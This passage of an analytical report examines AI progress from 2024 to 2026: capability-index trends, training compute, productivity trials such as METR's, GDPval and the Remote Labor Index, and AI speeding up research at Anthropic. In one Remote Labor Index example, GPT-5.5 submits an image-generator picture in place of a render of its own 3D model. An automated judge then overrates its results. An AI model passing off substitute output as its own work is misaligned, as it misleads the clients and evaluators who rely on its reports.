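More frequent releases can also distort a fitted trend. If analysts fit a curve only to the models that set records, a busy period supplies more data points than a quiet one and has more influence on the curve. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI addressed this problem by filling in the days between records. If one record-setting model scores y₀ on day t₀ and the next scores y₁ on day t₁, the value for any day t in between is

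y = y₀ + (y₁ − y₀)(t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀).

From GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, for example, the value rises by 0.29 points over 61 days, or about 0.005 points a day. If OpenAI had released another model halfway through those 61 days, with a score halfway between the two, it would have added a record without changing any daily value. Each day counts equally, whether it falls in GPT-4's long lead or in the busy autumn of 2025. The acceleration of 2024 also appeared in these daily values, so it was not simply a result of counting more releases.

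A smaller bias remains after interpolation because a record is the highest of several uncertain scores. If a score's 90% interval is 4 points wide, its standard error is about 1.2 points. With independent errors, the highest scorer among four equally capable models would appear about 1.3 points better than it is, and the highest among eight about 1.7. More releases can therefore raise the record slightly without any progress, but the effect is small compared with a gain of 12 points a year.

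### Why releases came closer together

More companies could afford to compete. Epoch AI identified 33 models, from a dozen developers, that were trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about half its estimate for GPT-4. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set records on the index in 2024 and 2025, however. In a crowded market, a company that holds a model back risks a rival releasing a better one first. Epoch AI believes such pressure influenced GPT-5. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

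Developers also learned to build several models from one pre-training run. Such a run takes months, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's took 90 to 165 days. It presumes that OpenAI built o1-preview, o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and the December 2024 preview of o3 on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. It estimates that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the computation used to train the base model.

Extra spending on post-training was unusually good value at first. According to Epoch AI, until around September 2024 most language models used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. New methods then made tripling post-training computation at least as useful as tripling pre-training computation. In Epoch AI's example, a model that previously needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could perform equally well with $20 million of pre-training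 and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI describes this tenfold saving on pre-training as a rough estimate based on limited data.

This advantage was bound to shrink. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training computation that started at 1% of pre-training would reach 10% after four months and equal pre-training after eight. Further increases would then add substantially to the cost of the whole model.

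Smaller models sped up reinforcement learning because they complete the many attempts it requires in less time. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and the leading models of December 2024 at about a tenth of that size.

Two of the record-setting models in the table, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, were more powerful versions of models already on sale. Without them, o3 would have led for 113 days instead of 55, and GPT-5 for 103 instead of 61.

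### From the end of training to release

Developers also seem to have shortened the wait between finishing a model and releasing it, but the evidence is patchy. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then tested and adjusted it for about seven months before releasing it. Epoch AI believes GPT-4.5's training probably ended in September 2024, about five months before its release.

For many later models, the best available clue to when training ended is the date when outside testers got access. miclchen used an AI model to collect these dates from public documents for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and spot-checked the results. OpenAI gave testers access to versions of GPT-4o about ten weeks before launch. METR received o1-preview nine days before its release and GPT-5 four weeks before. An access date shows that some version of the model existed by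 then, but not when OpenAI finished training it. The end of training is also hard to define for reasoning models, because the developer may have finished the base model long before.

The wait did not shrink for every model, as the four months between o3's demonstration and its release show.

A shorter wait before release raises the best public score only once. If a developer cuts the wait from seven months to one, each later model comes out six months earlier. At 14 points a year, that brings forward 7 points of progress, and the public score then rises at the same pace as before. While the wait is shrinking, release dates make progress look faster than it is inside the laboratory. Daily interpolation cannot correct for this because it uses only released models. There are too few documented dates to tell how much shorter waits contributed to the acceleration of 2024.

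Shorter intervals between releases can also leave less time for safety testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before the model's release.

### Training computation by generation

Developers could hardly have released new models so often if each had required a much larger training run. These are Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used in each model's final training run. The estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 come from its list of large models, and the others come from its index data.

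| Model | Arithmetic operations | Multiple of GPT-4 | Epoch AI's confidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Low-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 | Low-precision |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 24 | Speculative |

These figures give GPT-5 slightly more training computation than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI considers the reverse very likely. The figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. Epoch AI estimated it by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training computation it knew. When it tested this method on known cases, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.

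An estimate based on the hardware gives a higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running them for 90 to 165 days comes to between 86 million and 396 million chip-hours. If each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the run took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Even the low end is almost twice the estimate for GPT-5.

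More computation did not reliably produce a better model. By these estimates, Grok 4 used roughly 7.6 times as much computation as GPT-5 but scored 3 points lower on the ECI. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation, while the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year.

Transformer reports that many in the industry disagreed with some commentators' view that GPT-5's modest training run showed larger models were no longer worth building. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead." The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may therefore have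 taken more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

### Had progress stalled with GPT-5?

When GPT-5 came out, the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". GPT-5 scored only 2.9 points higher than o3 on the ECI. Wildeford reported that Daniel Litt, a mathematician who tests new models, saw no noticeable improvement in mathematical work. In Epoch AI's own run of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1.

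GPT-5 also disappointed some people because OpenAI's demonstration of o3 in December 2024 had led them to expect extremely fast progress from reinforcement learning during 2025. Wildeford argues that GPT-5 would have been a leap if they had been right, and that its modest gain is strong evidence against their expectation.

The gain over GPT-4 was 23.8 points. According to Obsolete, the price of processing a million tokens fell from $37.50 with GPT-4 to $3.44 with GPT-5, and at least 136 newer models outscored GPT-4 on a composite of leading benchmarks. Obsolete adds that GPT-4 looked so impressive partly because people compared it with much older technology.

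GPT-5 was released 113 days after o3 and 877 days after GPT-4. Divided by those intervals, its gains over the two models are similar, at 9.5 points a year since o3 and 9.9 since GPT-4. The gain over o3 was small mainly because so little time had passed.

The reasoning models improved faster, at about 14 points a year. At that pace, the best score would have risen by 4.3 points in 113 days, not 2.9. But o3's 90% interval allows a gain of 1.5 to 4.7 points, or about 5 to 15 points a year, so the comparison with o3 is consistent with either a sharp slowdown or no slowdown.

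A forecast is a better test because it does not depend on choosing an older model for comparison afterwards. Wildeford's forecasting model had predicted a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR's initial result was 2 hours 17 minutes, below the central forecast but well within the interval, and Wildeford did not change his expectations for AI progress.

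The name GPT-5 also raised expectations. Wildeford thinks OpenAI should have given it to o1, while Obsolete suggests o3 would have deserved it more. If OpenAI had called o1 GPT-5, it would have appeared in 2024, 16.5 points ahead of GPT-4. GPT-5's launch also went badly. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, soon reversed that decision, and did not make clear which model was answering a user's question.

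By mid-November, GPT-5.1 had scored no higher than GPT-5, and GPT-5 Pro only 0.3 points higher, which might have strengthened the case for a stall. Four weeks later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 5.1 points above GPT-5, a rate of almost 15 points a year since August.

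## Trials on real work

A higher index score means that a model does better on tests, not necessarily that people finish their work sooner with its help or that a client would pay for what it produces. Researchers test whether AI helps people at work by running randomised trials, in which chance decides who may use it or on which tasks. They assess whether a model's own work is good enough by having experts compare it with a professional's.

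### Sixteen developers in early 2025

METR ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers were regular contributors to large open-source projects and had worked on those projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then usually decided whether they could use AI on the task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

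The researchers measured the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

After adjusting for task difficulty, the study found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Almost everyone had expected AI to save time.

| Estimate | Change in working time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
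| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well: their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times, and weeks of using it hardly corrected their view.

The developers' familiarity with their code probably explains much of the slowdown. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. METR's earlier comparison of maintainers with outside contractors also suggests that familiarity matters. Becker and colleagues caution that AI may well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

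Nobody had run the same trial with GPT-4 in 2023, so the result cannot show whether newer models were helping these developers more than older ones had.

### The same question in late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were switching to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI making no difference.

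The change between the trials is more informative. The ratio of working times fell 31%, from 1.19 for all the original developers to 0.82 for those who returned. If both estimates have 95% intervals and independent errors, the interval for the drop is roughly 5% to 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Selection bias is a bigger problem than chance. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. In a survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Recorded times were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

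METR believes the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), compares an overall speedup of about 6% with one of about 20% based on assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high values.

### Novices in a laboratory

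Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

On the main measure, completing a core series of tasks, 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is not a significant difference (P = 0.759). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

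These models had outscored experts on written biology tests, but their scores were a poor guide to how much they would help a novice. Participants with AI seem to have noticed this, as they rated it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. Over the same period, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work

For a comparison across several generations, the best available source is GDPval, a test that OpenAI designed and runs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they built it:

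1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, and chose occupations in each that have high total wages and involve mostly digital work. This gave 44 occupations.
2. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides.
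3. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's product with the professional's, without labels showing which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average.

The experts could sometimes guess the source anyway, because the models have recognisable styles and Grok's output occasionally included its name. The tasks would take a professional about seven hours on average. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model's work won or tied. The results up to August 2025 come from Patwardhan and colleagues, and the later ones from OpenAI's launch announcements, beginning with *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025).

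| Model | Release | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 84.9% |

With 220 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives each score a margin of error of up to about 6 points either way. The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is far larger.

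GPT-5.2 then gained another 32 points in four months, but more than half of that came from ties. Clear wins rose from 35.5% to 49.8%, while ties rose from about 3% to 21%. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and a prompt telling it to check its files carefully raised its win rate by 5 points. Some of GPT-5.2's gain may therefore come from better tools and tidier documents.

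OpenAI has a stake in the results, although it reported that a competitor's model came first in the original comparison. It also published the 220 graded tasks, so any developer could train models for them. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

### What a win rate is worth in hours

Winning 39% of comparisons does not mean saving 39% of the work, because someone has to check the product and redo it if it is not good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time as

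T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R the time to review its product, w its win rate and H the time a professional needs to do the task alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, so T is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. For GPT-4o the result is 464 minutes, 15% longer than working without it.

By this formula, a model saves time only if it wins more than about 28% of comparisons, a threshold OpenAI's models crossed between GPT-4o and o3. A steady rise in quality can therefore turn a loss of time into a saving fairly suddenly. The models METR's developers used in early 2025 may have been below a similar threshold. However, the GDPval figures are calculations, and no professionals worked this way in the study.

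### Whole projects on the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI tested models on 240 complete freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They bought most of the projects from freelancers, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The projects cover areas such as product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours.

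Three evaluators judge each AI result. It passes if at least two of them decide that it meets the brief as well as the professional's work did and that a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the agent Manus did best, passing on 2.5% of projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Each system passed on only two to six projects, which is too few to rank them. The 95% interval for Manus is about 1% to 5%.

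Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI results, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted files in about 18%. Failures included an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

Scores rose sharply in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

| Model | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
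| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* both reported the top score as 16.1% in July 2026. The difference is far smaller than the margin of error, which runs from about 12% to 21%.

Better models account for only part of this rise. For the last three models in the table, the testers used stronger scaffolds, including a second agent that gave criticism until it approved the work or the budget ran out. They allowed up to 24 hours and usually $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices. They have not published a test of the older models under the same conditions, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the models.

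### Why 71% on one test and 2.5% on the other

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons but succeeded on only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. Differences in scoring explain little of this gap, since both tests compare the model's work with a professional's and count equal quality as a success.

Task length does not seem to explain the gap, even though the freelance projects take more than twice as long as GDPval tasks at the median. Models did win less often on longer GDPval tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as human working time rose. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some programming work in minutes that would take a person hours. These results also limit how far METR's time horizons apply outside software.

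Models probably did better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index mainly because the two test different kinds of work. GDPval tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, and OpenAI supplies the full context in the request. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index more often call for 3D models, animation or drawings, which an agent must inspect visually to find its mistakes. Frontier models were weak at simple visual tasks throughout 2025. They did well on Remote Labor Index projects that mainly involved writing a report or coding an interactive chart.

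Checking such work is just as hard for a model. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its crude 3D model. The testers had adjusted an automated judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human judges.

Neither test covers work that depends on colleagues or conversations with a client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models that score higher on such benchmarks to be more useful, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole profession.

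### Which results compare generations

| Study | Comparison | What changed besides the models |
|---|---|---|
| METR's two trials | Early-2025 tools with late-2025 tools | Pay, choice of tasks, use of agents |
| GDPval | GPT-4o with later models, up to GPT-5.5 | Tools available to the models |
| Remote Labor Index | Models of 2025 with models of 2026 | Scaffolds, time and spending limits |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 models with no model | Not applicable: one date only |

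No study in the table includes the original GPT-4, so none measures the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on real work. GDPval comes closest, and its results suggest that the gains of 2024 and 2025 extended well beyond mathematics and programming, which carry the most weight in the newer parts of the composite indexes.

The Remote Labor Index could barely measure progress within 2025, since GPT-5.2 succeeded on only two more projects than GPT-5. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the score rose by 46 points on GDPval and by less than 5 on the Remote Labor Index. The gains are much closer in log-odds, at about 2.2 and 1.4, but the second figure is based on a rise from 4 projects to 15 and partly reflects a better scaffold.

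## Forecasts from the trend checked against 2026

The 2026 freelance-project scores used new scaffolds and larger budgets, so they are a poor test of whether the pace of 2024 and 2025 lasted. The composite index and the time horizon are better tests. Epoch AI and METR estimated their growth rates before nearly all of the year's models came out, so those rates can be extended and compared with the later results. Such extrapolations can be far off, as with the largest developers' context windows, which in late 2026 were about 150 times shorter than their trend implied.

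### Nine months on the index

Epoch AI's bent line, fitted to data up to December 2025, gave a pace of 8.3 points a year before the break of April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it. The last record in those data was GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.7 and came out on 11 December 2025. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 266 days later, on 3 September 2026. That is 0.728 of a year, so the two rates give

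154.7 + 15.5 × 0.728 = 166.0 and 154.7 + 8.3 × 0.728 = 160.7.

Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. The forecast from the newer pace was within about a point of that score, and the forecast from the older pace was about six points too low. Allowing for the uncertainty in both rates, the newer pace gives a range of 164.2 to 167.8, and the older one gives 159.1 to 162.7.

Refitting the index can move a score by about a point. GPT-5.2 Pro's score, for example, had risen to 155.1 by September. A change of that size matters when comparing 166 with 167, but it cannot close a six-point gap.

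The scores in between show how long such a test takes. This table starts from the refitted 155.1. All the measured scores except GPT-6 Astra's come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Record-setting model | Release in 2026 | At 8.3 points a year | At 15.5 points a year | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 156.3 | 157.4 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 157.0 | 158.6 | 158.6 |
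| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 158.1 | 160.7 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 159.2 | 162.7 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 161.1 | 166.4 | 167 |

The two paths move apart by only 7.2 points a year, and the 90% interval for a leading model extends about 3 points either side of its score. It therefore takes about five months for the paths to separate enough to be distinguished by a single new record. The record in February was still on the slower path, but it was too early to conclude that progress had returned to the old pace.

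The September result does not show whether the pace was still rising. The quadratic curve fits the 2023 to 2025 records about as well as the bent line does, but its forecast for September is two or three points higher. The actual best score, 167, lies between the two forecasts.

A later score is harder to interpret. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, a new record. The 15.5-point pace leads to about 169 by then. Epoch AI's newer line, fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026, gives 168, with a 90% interval that ends at about 174, so the record is at the very top of that interval. But Epoch AI had refitted the scale again. GPT-4 now scores 122, four points less than in September, and the top scores may have risen by a similar amount. The November record may be the start of a faster rise, or it may be partly due to the new scale.

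### Twelve hours in February

The time horizon forecast starts from GPT-5, with 214 minutes on 7 August 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 182 days later. If the horizon doubles every d days, it should have reached 214 × 2^(182/d) minutes by then. METR's January estimates give three values of d, depending on the first year included in the fit.

| Doubling time | Fitted to models from | Horizon expected on 5 February | The same, if GPT-5's horizon was 20% shorter |
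|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 | 6.8 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 | 9.3 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 | 14.7 hours | 11.8 hours |

METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That figure includes METR's March 2026 correction, but GPT-5's 214 minutes and the three doubling times predate it. The last column shows the forecasts if the correction shortened GPT-5's horizon by 20%, the largest reduction METR reported. Depending on the size of GPT-5's correction, the 12-hour measurement is either between the forecasts from the two faster rates or almost exactly on the fastest, and it is well above the slowest either way.

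One model is weak evidence, though. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and METR's figure for it was about six and a half hours, close to the forecast from the slowest rate. These trends follow the best model available, so Claude Opus 4.6 is the right comparison. But if Anthropic had waited a few months to release it, the horizon would have appeared to be growing at its old pace again.

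Results from later models cannot resolve the question because METR has too few long tasks. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that 12 hours was already close to the most the tasks could measure, since longer ones are increasingly expensive to build and validate. It is hard to tell 17 hours from 40 hours when there are so few failures left to fit a curve to.

Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes, the fastest of the three rates passes METR's 16-hour limit in mid-February 2026, the middle one in May and the slowest in October. Globaia gives a time horizon of about 17 hours for the best model METR had measured by April. Even with a large error, that figure is hard to reconcile with the slowest rate, which gives 8.4 hours by then, but it is weak evidence for or against the other two. When METR added the first models of 2026, the doubling time for the trend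 since 2023 barely changed, from 131 days to 129.

### Was it a temporary boost?

A growth rate can hold for nine months even if its cause is running out. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about how long the recent rate can last, describes a scenario in which growth gets only a temporary boost. It estimates that horizons grew three- to fourfold a year before 2024, about as fast as the computation that developers used. In the scenario, reinforcement learning then raised this to about tenfold a year without computation growing any faster. The extra growth weakens in 2026 and is gone in 2027, when the horizon again doubles only every seven months.

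The boost would still leave a lasting gain. Doubling every 3.5 months for two years gives 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the older rate. Horizons would end up about ten times longer than without the boost, a head start of roughly two years.

The essay also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that most recent gains came from inference scaling, which means using more computation for each answer. If so, progress should soon return to its pre-2024 rate, because each further gain makes every answer more expensive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has published a reply.

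The argument depends on three claims, some better supported than others. One is that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning caused the faster pace. This is plausible, since progress on most of the measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 report sped up when reasoning models appeared. Scores on the index still depend heavily on reasoning in 2026. GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI's fast version, scored 143.6, about 15 points below GPT-5.5, which had come out two weeks earlier. That gap is as large as a year of progress, though the two models may differ in more than the length of their reasoning.

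The gains from reinforcement learning, at least, become expensive to repeat once it uses as much computation as pre-training. At the growth rate that Epoch AI cites, this would have happened in about May 2025. Yet the best ECI score kept rising by about 15 points a year until September 2026. Either developers increased reinforcement learning much more slowly than they could have, or something else drove the gains as it became expensive.

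OpenAI's Pro models use extra computation on each question, and their lead over the ordinary versions on the index grew from 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 to 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Part of the record in early 2026 therefore came from using more computation per answer, as Ord's argument would suggest.

Longer answers account for only a small part of the progress, however. From GPT-5.2 in December to GPT-5.6 Sol in July, neither of them a Pro model, the score rose by 7.8 points in 210 days, a rate of 13.5 points a year. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest-scoring of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 156.2, higher than GPT-5.2 Pro seven months earlier. The ordinary and smaller versions did not fall behind, as they should have if progress had come mainly from longer answers.

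The remaining claim is that nothing replaces the boost once it fades. The two sides disagree most about this claim, and most of the new evidence from 2026 bears on it.

### AI's part in its own development

Those who expect the faster pace to last often point to AI's growing role in AI research. Anthropic has published the most data on this. According to Globaia's summary, the company divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each month how much of each kind Claude did. Claude was counted as leading a task if it did most of it from a general request and a person approved the result. It led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August. No part of the work was fully automated. Claude itself produced the ratings, but they matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time, compared with 35% for two staff members rating the same task.

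The share of work that AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds that work up. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the speedup from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. A standard economics formula shows how such an inference can work. If output equals code^s × other work^(1−s), and the other work stays the same, then eight times the code multiplies output by 8^s. If s is one third, output doubles.

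The result assumes that a line of code is still as useful and concise as it was before agents began writing code. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him and that only Claude has checked the mathematics. METR's trials with programmers are another reason for caution, because developers in early 2025 believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

Speeding up researchers does not necessarily speed up progress either, because experiments still take time and computation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the overall effect. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff, data on training and computation, and unreleased models' results.

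METR fitted trend lines to the scores of Anthropic's released and unreleased models on the company's own version of the ECI. Globaia reads the slopes from METR's chart as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

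METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause of the speed-up. It guesses that AI use accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treats as very weak evidence.

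### How far the evidence from Anthropic reaches

Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the decision. He argued that explaining the cause of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

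Anthropic's own account does not seem exaggerated. METR reviewed the risk report that the company published in August and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a partial check. Anthropic's best score rose by 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It then rose by 23 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 1.7 times as fast. But the next large model, Claude Opus 5, did not beat Fable 5 in July. Measured up to that date, the pace is 19 points a year, 1.4 times the earlier one. The public scores are therefore consistent with either a lasting change in pace or a single step. As thezvi points out, the unreleased models made the single step a less convincing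 explanation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

The same scores also show that Anthropic was catching up. Claude Opus 4.5 was 3 points behind Gemini 3 Pro when it came out. From GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5, the highest score from any developer rose at 15 points a year, hardly faster than in 2025. According to Globaia, METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR thinks the lower figure is more accurate if Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025, but too low if those rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

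METR lists other reasons for doubt. The index mostly uses tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Claude Opus 4's small gain on the ECI is consistent with such slow growth. But METR may have underestimated the speed-up if automation is already spreading to more kinds of research.

AI assistance may explain why the pace did not fall back after the break of 2024, but it cannot explain the break itself, because models were then far too weak to help much with research. If reinforcement learning became more expensive just as AI began to save researchers time, the time saved could have offset the added expense and kept the record rising at about 15 points a year. Both sides of the dispute would then be partly right. But the evidence that AI has a large effect on research comes from one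 company, and nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google.

### What forecasters expected

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is the best-known forecast of AI speeding up its own development. In it, AI agents take over AI research and create increasingly capable successors. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since revised their expectations in both directions.

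AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost everything. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and added that the team's expectations had been later than 2027 from the start.

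Much of the change came from the forecasters' model itself. They had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding completely. METR's assessment contradicts that assumption, at least for Anthropic, and the forecasters reversed it in November 2026. According to Globaia, they started from METR's assessment that the pace had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the doubling, and inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is about 1.74). That is about five months ahead of the original scenario. In August, even the most optimistic of them had given such a pace less than a 4% chance.

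According to thezvi, Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. These forecasts were clearly too low if METR's central estimate is right, but Greenblatt's was about right if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range.

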